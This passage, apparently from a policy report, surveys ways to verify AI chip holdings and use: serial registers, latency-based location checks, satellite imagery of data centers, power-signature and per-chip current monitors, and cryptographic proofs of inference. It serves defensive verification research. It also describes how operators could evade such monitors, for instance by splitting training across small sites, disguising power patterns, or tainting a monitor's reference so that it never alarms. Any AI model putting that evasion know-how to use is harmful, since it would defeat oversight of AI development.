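**Serial-number registers.** The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer in a register, and later owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped the chip. An inspector could then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 37% of a company's chips were missing, as in the Megaspeed figures, a sample of ten would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

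A new register would leave out the millions of chips already sold, but this would matter less each year. If sales kept doubling every nine months, then 18 months after the register began, the earlier chips would make up a quarter of all the computing power sold by then. The larger problem is that the register could not cover Huawei's chips unless China joined. Owners may also object to a list that shows where their computing power is.

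One inspection isn't enough to rule out smuggling. A broker in one of the smuggling cases said that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Inspectors would have to return with little warning and test the chips themselves, because a smuggler can put a serial-number label on an empty box.

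**Location verification** would let a regulator check more often without visiting. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Johor and would need almost 20 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than the speed of light allows.

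A slow reply or no reply is harder to interpret, since the chip may have been smuggled, switched off or connected to a bad network. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also reply from somewhere else. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen examined what these methods can and can't do for export controls in a 2026 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly see location verification as a good option for detecting smuggling.

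Even an imperfect location check would be valuable for the chip balance. If 95% of a company's chips responded from the right place, inspectors could concentrate on the other 5%. Regulators could also estimate the detection rate more directly by comparing the chips that stopped responding with the cases they already knew about.

A new US export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments to qualifying users with headquarters in the United States don't need a license, but exporters must report them. The US government should therefore get much better records of chips entering countries where it sees a risk of diversion, though the records won't show whether the chips stay there.

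The rule also covers chips that never enter China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it, wants to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export controls. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than the peak capacity of about 760 H100s. Data centers that were already above this limit have 90 days to get a license.

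A chip balance can't check compliance with this part of the rule, because it shows where chips are but not who is using them. The rule may also increase smuggling even as it improves the records, because some Chinese companies may buy smuggled chips if they can no longer rent computing power abroad. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months.

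## Observing data centers from outside

Sales records can show that a company bought 200,000 chips, but not that the chips are running. To check whether they are, outsiders can look for AI data centers, which are large and hot. Anyone who can afford satellite images can estimate a data center's power capacity without asking its owner.

The nearest equivalent in emissions work is Climate TRACE, a coalition of nonprofits, universities and technology companies that Al Gore helped to found. Charitable donors fund it, and its early donors included Google's philanthropic arm. It publishes free emissions estimates for individual power plants, factories and other sources worldwide. For some power plants, its researchers use software to estimate output from satellite images of the vapor rising from cooling towers. They train the software on plants that report their output, then apply it to plants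 that don't.

In 2022, Climate TRACE estimated that oil and gas emissions in some countries were up to three times what their governments had reported. A gap like that is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Climate TRACE can't observe most sources directly, so it often relies on typical values. Other researchers have found its figures for traffic emissions in American cities much too low. Estimates of data centers have the same weakness when they rely on assumptions about things the images don't show.

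### Who is watching

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes Epoch AI, which produced many of the chip estimates in earlier sections, as a nonprofit research institute. Grants pay for much of Epoch AI's work, and it also sells custom research. It publishes its estimates with annotated images and calculations. Its database started with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and those sites now hold an estimated 46% of global AI computing capacity.

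SemiAnalysis sells a much larger database to clients. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say the company tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China and more than 1,000 inside it, including many that aren't for AI. They put China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts and note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Their figure may well be the best of these, but only paying clients can see the data on individual buildings behind it.

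The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank known for studying nuclear weapons with satellite images, has published a free guide to reading images of data centers. GovAI, an AI policy research group, funded the work through a fellowship. The guide's author also helped build Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the guide and the database isn't independent confirmation.

### Finding a site and reading the images

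Epoch AI first learned of most of the sites in its database from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, according to its *Methodology*. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county. They found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

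From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together give it away:

- **Cooling equipment**, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the building.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered in electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out.

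A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers no more than 50 centimeters of ground, and sharper ones to pick out the small fans on some cooling units. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, so they show cleared land and new roofs but not fans. A recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a small research group can check a site occasionally but can't watch it continuously.

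Local permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, and when they do, the generators' total capacity is a good guide to the site's peak power. The largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so an analyst who relied on the permit alone would underestimate their peak power.

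### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst who has measured the units in an image can then use this formula:

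IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates the power of the whole facility by multiplying the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

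At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives about 30 megawatts of cooling per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in total. A permit for the site states the capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute provide one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

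144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling capacity, and IT power is somewhat lower. Cooling capacity must lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead here is between 1 and 1.2, and IT power is between 175 and 211 megawatts.

These are also estimates of how much power the building could use, because an image shows how many fans a cooling tower has but not how fast they turn. Epoch AI's *Data centers* says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because chips sometimes sit idle or need maintenance.

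To convert a data center's power into computing capacity, an analyst has to know which chips it uses, and companies often don't disclose this. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can affect the capacity estimate more than a typical error in the power estimate, since a megawatt of GB200s has nearly 1.8 times the computing capacity of a megawatt of H100s.

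There is also some risk of circular reasoning. Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns by studying xAI's data centers. Epoch AI avoids using that estimate to work out what is in those data centers, but an outsider could easily compare the two figures and mistake their agreement for evidence.

### Six estimates for one site

Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center that OpenAI uses. Some came from direct reports and others from Epoch AI's own models of the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building.

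Epoch AI compared the six estimates rather than averaging them, and settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, well below the range's midpoint of 164.5. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen a higher number. The choice matters because the 43 megawatts between 147 and 190 would power roughly 15,000 GB200s, including their cooling, in every building.

The sources probably weren't six independent measurements either. Crusoe, the site's developer, had published information on the power capacity and the number of chips, so an estimate based on the chips could repeat any mistake or exaggeration in what Crusoe published.

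### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch estimates that a site has 100 megawatts, the true figure would be between 71 and 140 megawatts about four times out of five. That estimate would cast serious doubt on a company's claim of 300 megawatts, but not on a claim of 120.

The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of the figure it used for comparison. But its researchers had initially found larger errors and adjusted the model using the same data, so the model is probably less accurate at new sites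 than these results suggest.

Epoch AI estimated the power use of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts after mistaking its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which need a different model. Analysts could tell that something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same mistake had produced a believable number, that number might still be in the database.

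Some data centers are hard to spot from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one data center of this design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. By the earlier conversion, 50,000 Trainium2s would be equivalent to about 33,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and produce more heat. Its database also lacks many small sites because news reports are less likely to mention them.

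Images don't show who is using the chips either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 123,000 H100 chips, but says only that they "possibly" belong to ByteDance. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from other companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Outsiders can therefore check a claim about one site much more easily than a claim about all the computing capacity a company uses.

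### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are particularly good at showing whether construction has reached the stage a company claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. The steel frame doesn't seem to have been nearly complete until August, although the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

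According to the guide, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. The photographs and public complaints led the company to begin removing the extra turbines. By October, it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image showed 12.

The turbine case had some of the same advantages as the discovery of illegal CFC-11. The rule set a clear number, everyone knew which company was responsible, and the company could fix the problem without much difficulty. Estimates of the site's total power were much less precise. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300.

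### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Online permits are most useful in the United States. For Huawei's data center in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, Epoch AI had to rely much more on images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone had few cooling towers or none, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings, in the other two zones, had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

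Several clues suggested that three of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades move between a satellite's recordings of different colors. Cars were parked outside one building. The fourth building showed no such signs, but a local government announced in September 2026 that it had passed a formal completion step. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* predicts that it will start operating in late December.

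The images couldn't show how full the buildings were. Epoch AI assumed about 76% of the capacity was in use, because that was the reported occupancy rate for server racks across the wider Horinger development area. This lowered its estimate for the three running buildings to 170 megawatts. If Huawei had filled its own buildings completely, the true figure would be almost a third higher.

Epoch AI then used its estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that there were probably about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs inside. Together they equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March. The check shows that enough chips existed, but not that they went to Horinger.

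An estimate this wide can still show that the site is much smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, because even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But if Huawei declared 50,000 H100e at the site, or 130,000, these images couldn't disprove either figure.

### The dispute over hidden sites

All the sites above were already known. Finding a data center that its owner wants to hide is much harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers.

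The chances depend heavily on size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined what the outside of a building would reveal:

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | What the cooling looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
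| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e and above are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. The figure relies on a single test, in which software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. They don't rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly predicts that outsiders can detect large sites from images and unusual energy use, but not always when a country tries hard to hide them.

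In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that checkers should focus on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, and they give three reasons.

A government could split a large training run among many small sites, such as 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. Each small site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could fit inside an existing data center. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

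Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centers have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power use when they wrote. Inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data center would waste most of their time, and they would need access to sensitive sites such as a government's classified networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so following the chips from those factories should be easier than searching the world for data centers.

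The first argument seems the strongest, and Koopmanschap and Barten's results support it, because a site with 5,000 H100s is too small to detect reliably. The second argument has probably weakened as AI's share of data-center power has grown. MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart did their work, repeats the advice to track chips first in its *Summary*.

But tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data. They think further work could trace most of the others, leaving about a million untraced. In theory, that would be enough for 200 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each. So checkers would have to search for existing sites at least once, when an agreement began, however well they tracked chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would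 benefit from both tracking chips and watching data centers, but think that watching data centers may be enough for a government that only wants to regulate its own companies.

Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. Suppose software examines 100,000 large buildings, five of which are secret data centers, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it finds all five, it will also flag about 1,000 other buildings, and somebody will have to determine which ones are the data centers.

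This is why Baker and colleagues expect images to help most when inspectors have the right to visit suspicious sites. On their own, images wouldn't reveal a data center that a government built underwater or disguised as something else. But hiding one this way costs more and involves more people. Only a few companies have experience with underwater data centers, for example, and a government that hired one would have to trust the company's staff not to reveal the project.

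## Checking what the chips are used for

A company could truthfully declare 100,000 chips, show inspectors all of them, and still use them to train a model it had promised not to train. The best evidence for telling training from inference is the electricity the chips draw, and it gets better the closer the meter is to the chip.

### Electricity totals

National totals are the easiest electricity figures to get. The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A training run that drew 150 megawatts for 100 days, enough for roughly 100,000 chips, would use 0.36 terawatt-hours, less than a thousandth of the world total. The run might stand out in a small country's statistics, but so might an equally large site that only answered users' questions. National totals also include data centers that store videos or process bank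 payments.

Under rules from 2024, the European Union requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report data on each site every year, including its energy and water use. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission keeps each site's report confidential and publishes totals for countries and for the EU as a whole. Many operators didn't file in the first round, so the data were far from complete.

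Even a complete set of reports would reveal little about what the chips are used for. A site that draws 50 megawatts on average uses 438 gigawatt-hours a year whether it trains models or runs them.

### The rhythm of training

Power readings taken every fraction of a second contain much more information. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step for part of a second, exchange results, and start again. Power draw drops by around 30% during each exchange, so it rises and falls about once a second. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because users' requests start and finish at different times.

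Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter for a whole site could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts, since a single overheating chip can slow the entire run, so they used a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone through noise. With five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. A utility meter that records a total every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm.

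The method also raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run, or about three a day at an innocent site. Combining the results over a day reduced false alarms to roughly one innocent site in a thousand. The researchers then simulated eight ways of disguising training. The most effective escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but their small experiments suggest it would require 93% more computation.

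All the site readings were simulated, however. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) could help with that comparison, because it supplies public readings, taken every tenth of a second, from H100 chips doing training, fine-tuning and inference.

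Legitimate activity could also produce misleading readings. Some inference runs in large synchronized batches, for example when a developer tests a model on thousands of questions, and its power use may have a rhythm similar to that of training. Some sites may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, which would flatten the signal unless the meter was between the batteries and the chips. Small training runs that the rules allow would also set off the detector.

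### How much computation a meter can rule out

A power meter is a poor guide to the amount of computing, because the energy each operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each of which can take between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and the meter shows 120 units of energy. The operator may have done only the declared work, using 1.2 units of energy for each unit of work. Or the operator may have used 0.8 for each, leaving 40 units of energy for 50 units of hidden work.

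Now suppose the verifier reruns some of the declared work and finds that each unit takes between 0.98 and 1.02 units of energy. The declared work must then have used at least 98 units of energy, and it can account for a meter reading of at most 102. That leaves at most 4 units of energy for hidden work, enough for only 5 units of work.

A second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), made this calculation with measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than the declared one.) This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a way to hide work equal to at least 0.41 times full capacity. With every restriction they considered, including the right to rerun declared work,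 the upper limit fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that still leaves room for hidden work equal to the full output of up to 5,900 chips.

### A probe on one chip

The signal is clearer at the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's numbers.

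They also disguised training in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth until they added a special rule. This is a general problem with software that learns from examples of cheating, because a cheat can try something new.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids the problem by fitting a model only to the work that the operator declares. The monitor flags anything else, so it needs no examples of AI training.

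The experiment used 23.4 hours of current recorded from one H200. The declared work was processing users' prompts, generating answers and idling. Other recordings contained training, some of it disguised in one of five ways. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of how the current fluctuated in each. Kimpson fitted the model to declared work, then used separate recordings of declared work to set the score above which a window counted as suspicious. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

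The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours behind that last figure, including when the false alarm went off. It generated answers for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be far too many at scale, because if 100,000 chips each had a monitor, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

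Also, an alarm means only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which may not be training a model. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during ordinary non-AI computing that wasn't on the list. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to questions but don't by themselves prove a violation.

### The need for an honest reference

The monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier uses to fit the model and set the alarm level. Kimpson tested what happens when part of the reference is missing:

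| Work in the reference | Hidden training on the test day | Alarms during declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, prompts and idle | Detected all 188 episodes | One, while idle |
| Answers only | Already in alarm when 164 of the 188 episodes began | Almost constant while idle |
| Answers only, but with idle also used to set the alarm level | Missed all 188 episodes | None |

A verifier would quickly notice the second problem. The third is much worse, because a broken monitor that never goes off looks just like a working one at an honest operator's site. An operator could also cause this failure deliberately by running some training while the verifier recorded the reference.

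Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers record over several sessions and make sure the operator can't train during any of them. A monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Verifiers should also run known training on the chip to see whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the failure in the table's last row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training. But a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss training that looks more like declared work.

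Many American power plants have a similar arrangement, with instruments in their chimneys that continuously measure the flow of gas and its concentration, so nobody has to guess an emission factor. Technicians check the instruments with gas of a known concentration, much as a verifier would check a probe using known training. The readings are accurate, but the plants' owners install the instruments because American law requires it. A government would need another country's consent to put an instrument in a chimney there, or a probe on a chip's power cable. The probe also measures only a side effect of the computing, while chimney instruments measure the emissions themselves.

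Kimpson and colleagues tested only one chip, far fewer than a data center has, and their model had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to cover every kind of declared work. They didn't test one probe on several chips at once. A probe for every chip would be expensive, but a shared meter would mix the chips' signals. They plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

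### Running the work again

An operator that cooperates more fully can let the verifier check the computing itself. The operator logs the declared model's inputs and outputs. The verifier picks entries at random, runs the model again on the same inputs and compares the results. If one logged output in 1,000 came from another model, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such output 95% of the time.

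Those logs contain customers' conversations and business secrets. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes that the operator keep the records and give the verifier only signed hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and if anyone changes the record, the hash no longer matches. When the verifier later asks about a piece of work, the operator must produce a record that matches the hash.

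One difficulty is that a model may not give exactly the same answer twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype that overcomes this. Another solution is to compare compact summaries of the model's internal calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* reports that one such method detected every unauthorized change of model, prompt or numerical precision in tests, with no false alarms.

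Rerunning logged work can't detect work left out of the log, so chips that spent half their time on secret training could still pass. But the verifier can also use a power meter, as in the example above, to look for more energy use than the logged work would need.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check that an answer came from a particular model without running the model again. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that locks in the numbers that make up the model without revealing them. The developer can then supply a proof that an answer came from that model, and others can check the proof without seeing the model. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

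*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Earlier methods were often many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but this overhead is still too much for proving every answer. If a verifier asked for proof of one answer in 1,000, chosen at random after the developer had committed to all of them, the proofs would add only about 7–10% to the GPU time.

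Proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but, like repeated work, they can't show that the other chips in the building were doing what the operator said.

### What new hardware could add

Some chips can already produce evidence of which software they are running. But relying on this evidence requires trusting the manufacturer, and *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that these features offer limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chip. The features also aren't generally practical yet for the largest models.

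*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is fairly optimistic about what could replace them. It concludes that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, states would equip data centers with hardware built only for verification and set up a separate data center that both sides had checked. That center could examine secret records and release only the result.

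The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions. It assumes, for example, that developers can split training among small, distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that intelligence agencies and militaries use AI for secret work. These assumptions make the conclusion more convincing, but the conclusion is still a judgment about equipment that states would have to develop and install. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

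### Whether to verify inference first

If states agreed to pause training, they would have to decide what to do with existing data centers. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools for checking what chips are used for aren't ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let states turn the data centers back on.

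Inference-only verification checks that chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. *AI 2040*, a published plan, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Inference is easier to check because the verifier knows which models are allowed and can test each answer separately. Checking inference is also commercially useful, since customers want to know which model they are paying for.

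Imperfect checks might be enough for a while. For example, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a partly trained model before anyone could move it out. The post guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked under such constraints, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That exception may matter, because METR thinks AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably.

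Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that these checks are useful but warns against devoting all or most technical and political effort to them. She writes that verifying training is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue. This could make an agreement easier to reach. If nobody can tell dangerous training from other training, such as that of small medical models, an agreement would have to ban both, and governments may refuse.

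Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In the earlier example, more than 60% of the computing went to writing the attempted answers, which is inference. An operator could have a permitted model write them at a site that passed every inference check, then send them to a secret site for training. Verifiers would have to monitor what left the first site or find the second.

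Starting with inference still seems sensible, because prototypes exist and companies have their own reasons to improve them. But work on training verification shouldn't wait until the prototypes are finished. Otherwise, governments that wanted to end a pause might have no way to allow limited training without giving up the checks.

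## A worked check of two companies' computing capacity

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief reported that the company's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Outsiders can check these figures. Because Friar was arguing that revenue had grown in step with compute, OpenAI had more reason to overstate its capacity than to understate it.

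### Completing the claim

Friar didn't say which date in each year the figures describe. Epoch AI assumes the end of the year. That fits a report by The Information that OpenAI had 230 megawatts at the start of 2024, which rounds to 0.2 GW. Friar said compute had grown 9.5-fold in two years, which is 1.9 divided by the rounded 0.2, but starting from 230 megawatts the growth would be 8.3-fold.

She also didn't say whether she meant IT power or facility power. If 1.9 GW was facility power, the IT power was only 1.1 to 1.7 GW. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that she meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes it and partly because a facility-power figure would imply surprisingly few chips. The second reason is a little circular, because analysts who choose a definition for its plausible result can't then use that result to support the declaration.

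The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's plans. The Information reported that the company expected to have about 2.4 GW by the end of 2025. Construction may have fallen behind, or the plan may have been stated in facility power. With an overhead of 1.26, 2.4 GW of facility power equals 1.9 GW of IT power, so in that case OpenAI hit its target exactly.

The claim leaves out some details, but Epoch AI thinks it most likely means that on 31 December 2025 OpenAI had access to computing equipment with a peak IT power of 1.9 GW, excluding equipment that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

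### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips, but it didn't say which ones. At the conversion rates given earlier, 1.9 GW would power about 1.3 million H100s, or GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

Epoch AI narrows this down by looking at when OpenAI added the capacity. The company added about 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that each addition had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about three months earlier. The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the delay between sale and use, because a longer delay means fewer of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells. OpenAI may also have received new chips sooner than Nvidia's average customer, in which case the estimate is too low.

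### Checking the result against spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. To estimate the number of chips from this, an analyst needs the rate of spending at the end of 2025, because that is the date of the claim. If spending grew steadily, that rate was about $24 billion a year. Epoch AI divides its own estimate of the rate by rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of roughly $1.70 per H100e per hour. At that price, total spending for 2025 would have given only 1.1 million H100e.

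| Date | Estimate from power (H100e) | Estimate from spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, which also supports reading 1.9 GW as a year-end figure. If it had been the average for a year in which capacity tripled, OpenAI would have ended the year with around 2.9 million H100e, well above the range estimated from spending.

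For 2024, the estimate from spending is 32% higher than the estimate from power. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 0.6 GW can't have been more than 0.65, but prices might. The two estimates would match if OpenAI had paid about $3 an hour, which is roughly what H100s rented for in 2023, before prices fell to the low $2s during 2024. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so it may still have been paying the older prices. The ranges overlap in any case, and Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they need fewer assumptions.

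A check this rough would probably have caught OpenAI if it had declared twice its real capacity, because the two ranges would then barely have overlapped, but it would have missed a 25% exaggeration.

### Models that Microsoft runs

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Epoch AI thinks this service could use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Including it could raise the 2025 estimate from 1.74 million to almost 2.2 million H100e, a much bigger change than the difference between the two methods.

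One reason to count it is that OpenAI historically received 20% of the revenue from these services, though it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. But OpenAI didn't pay for the chips and probably couldn't have moved them to research. An estimate of how widely people use OpenAI's models should therefore include these chips, while an estimate of how large a model OpenAI could train should leave them out.

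### An order for reading gaps

When a declaration and an outside estimate disagree, a checker should look for the cause in this order:

1. **Definitions.** Do both figures cover the same chips, in the same unit?
2. **Timing.** Do they describe the same date, or is one an average over a year of rapid growth?
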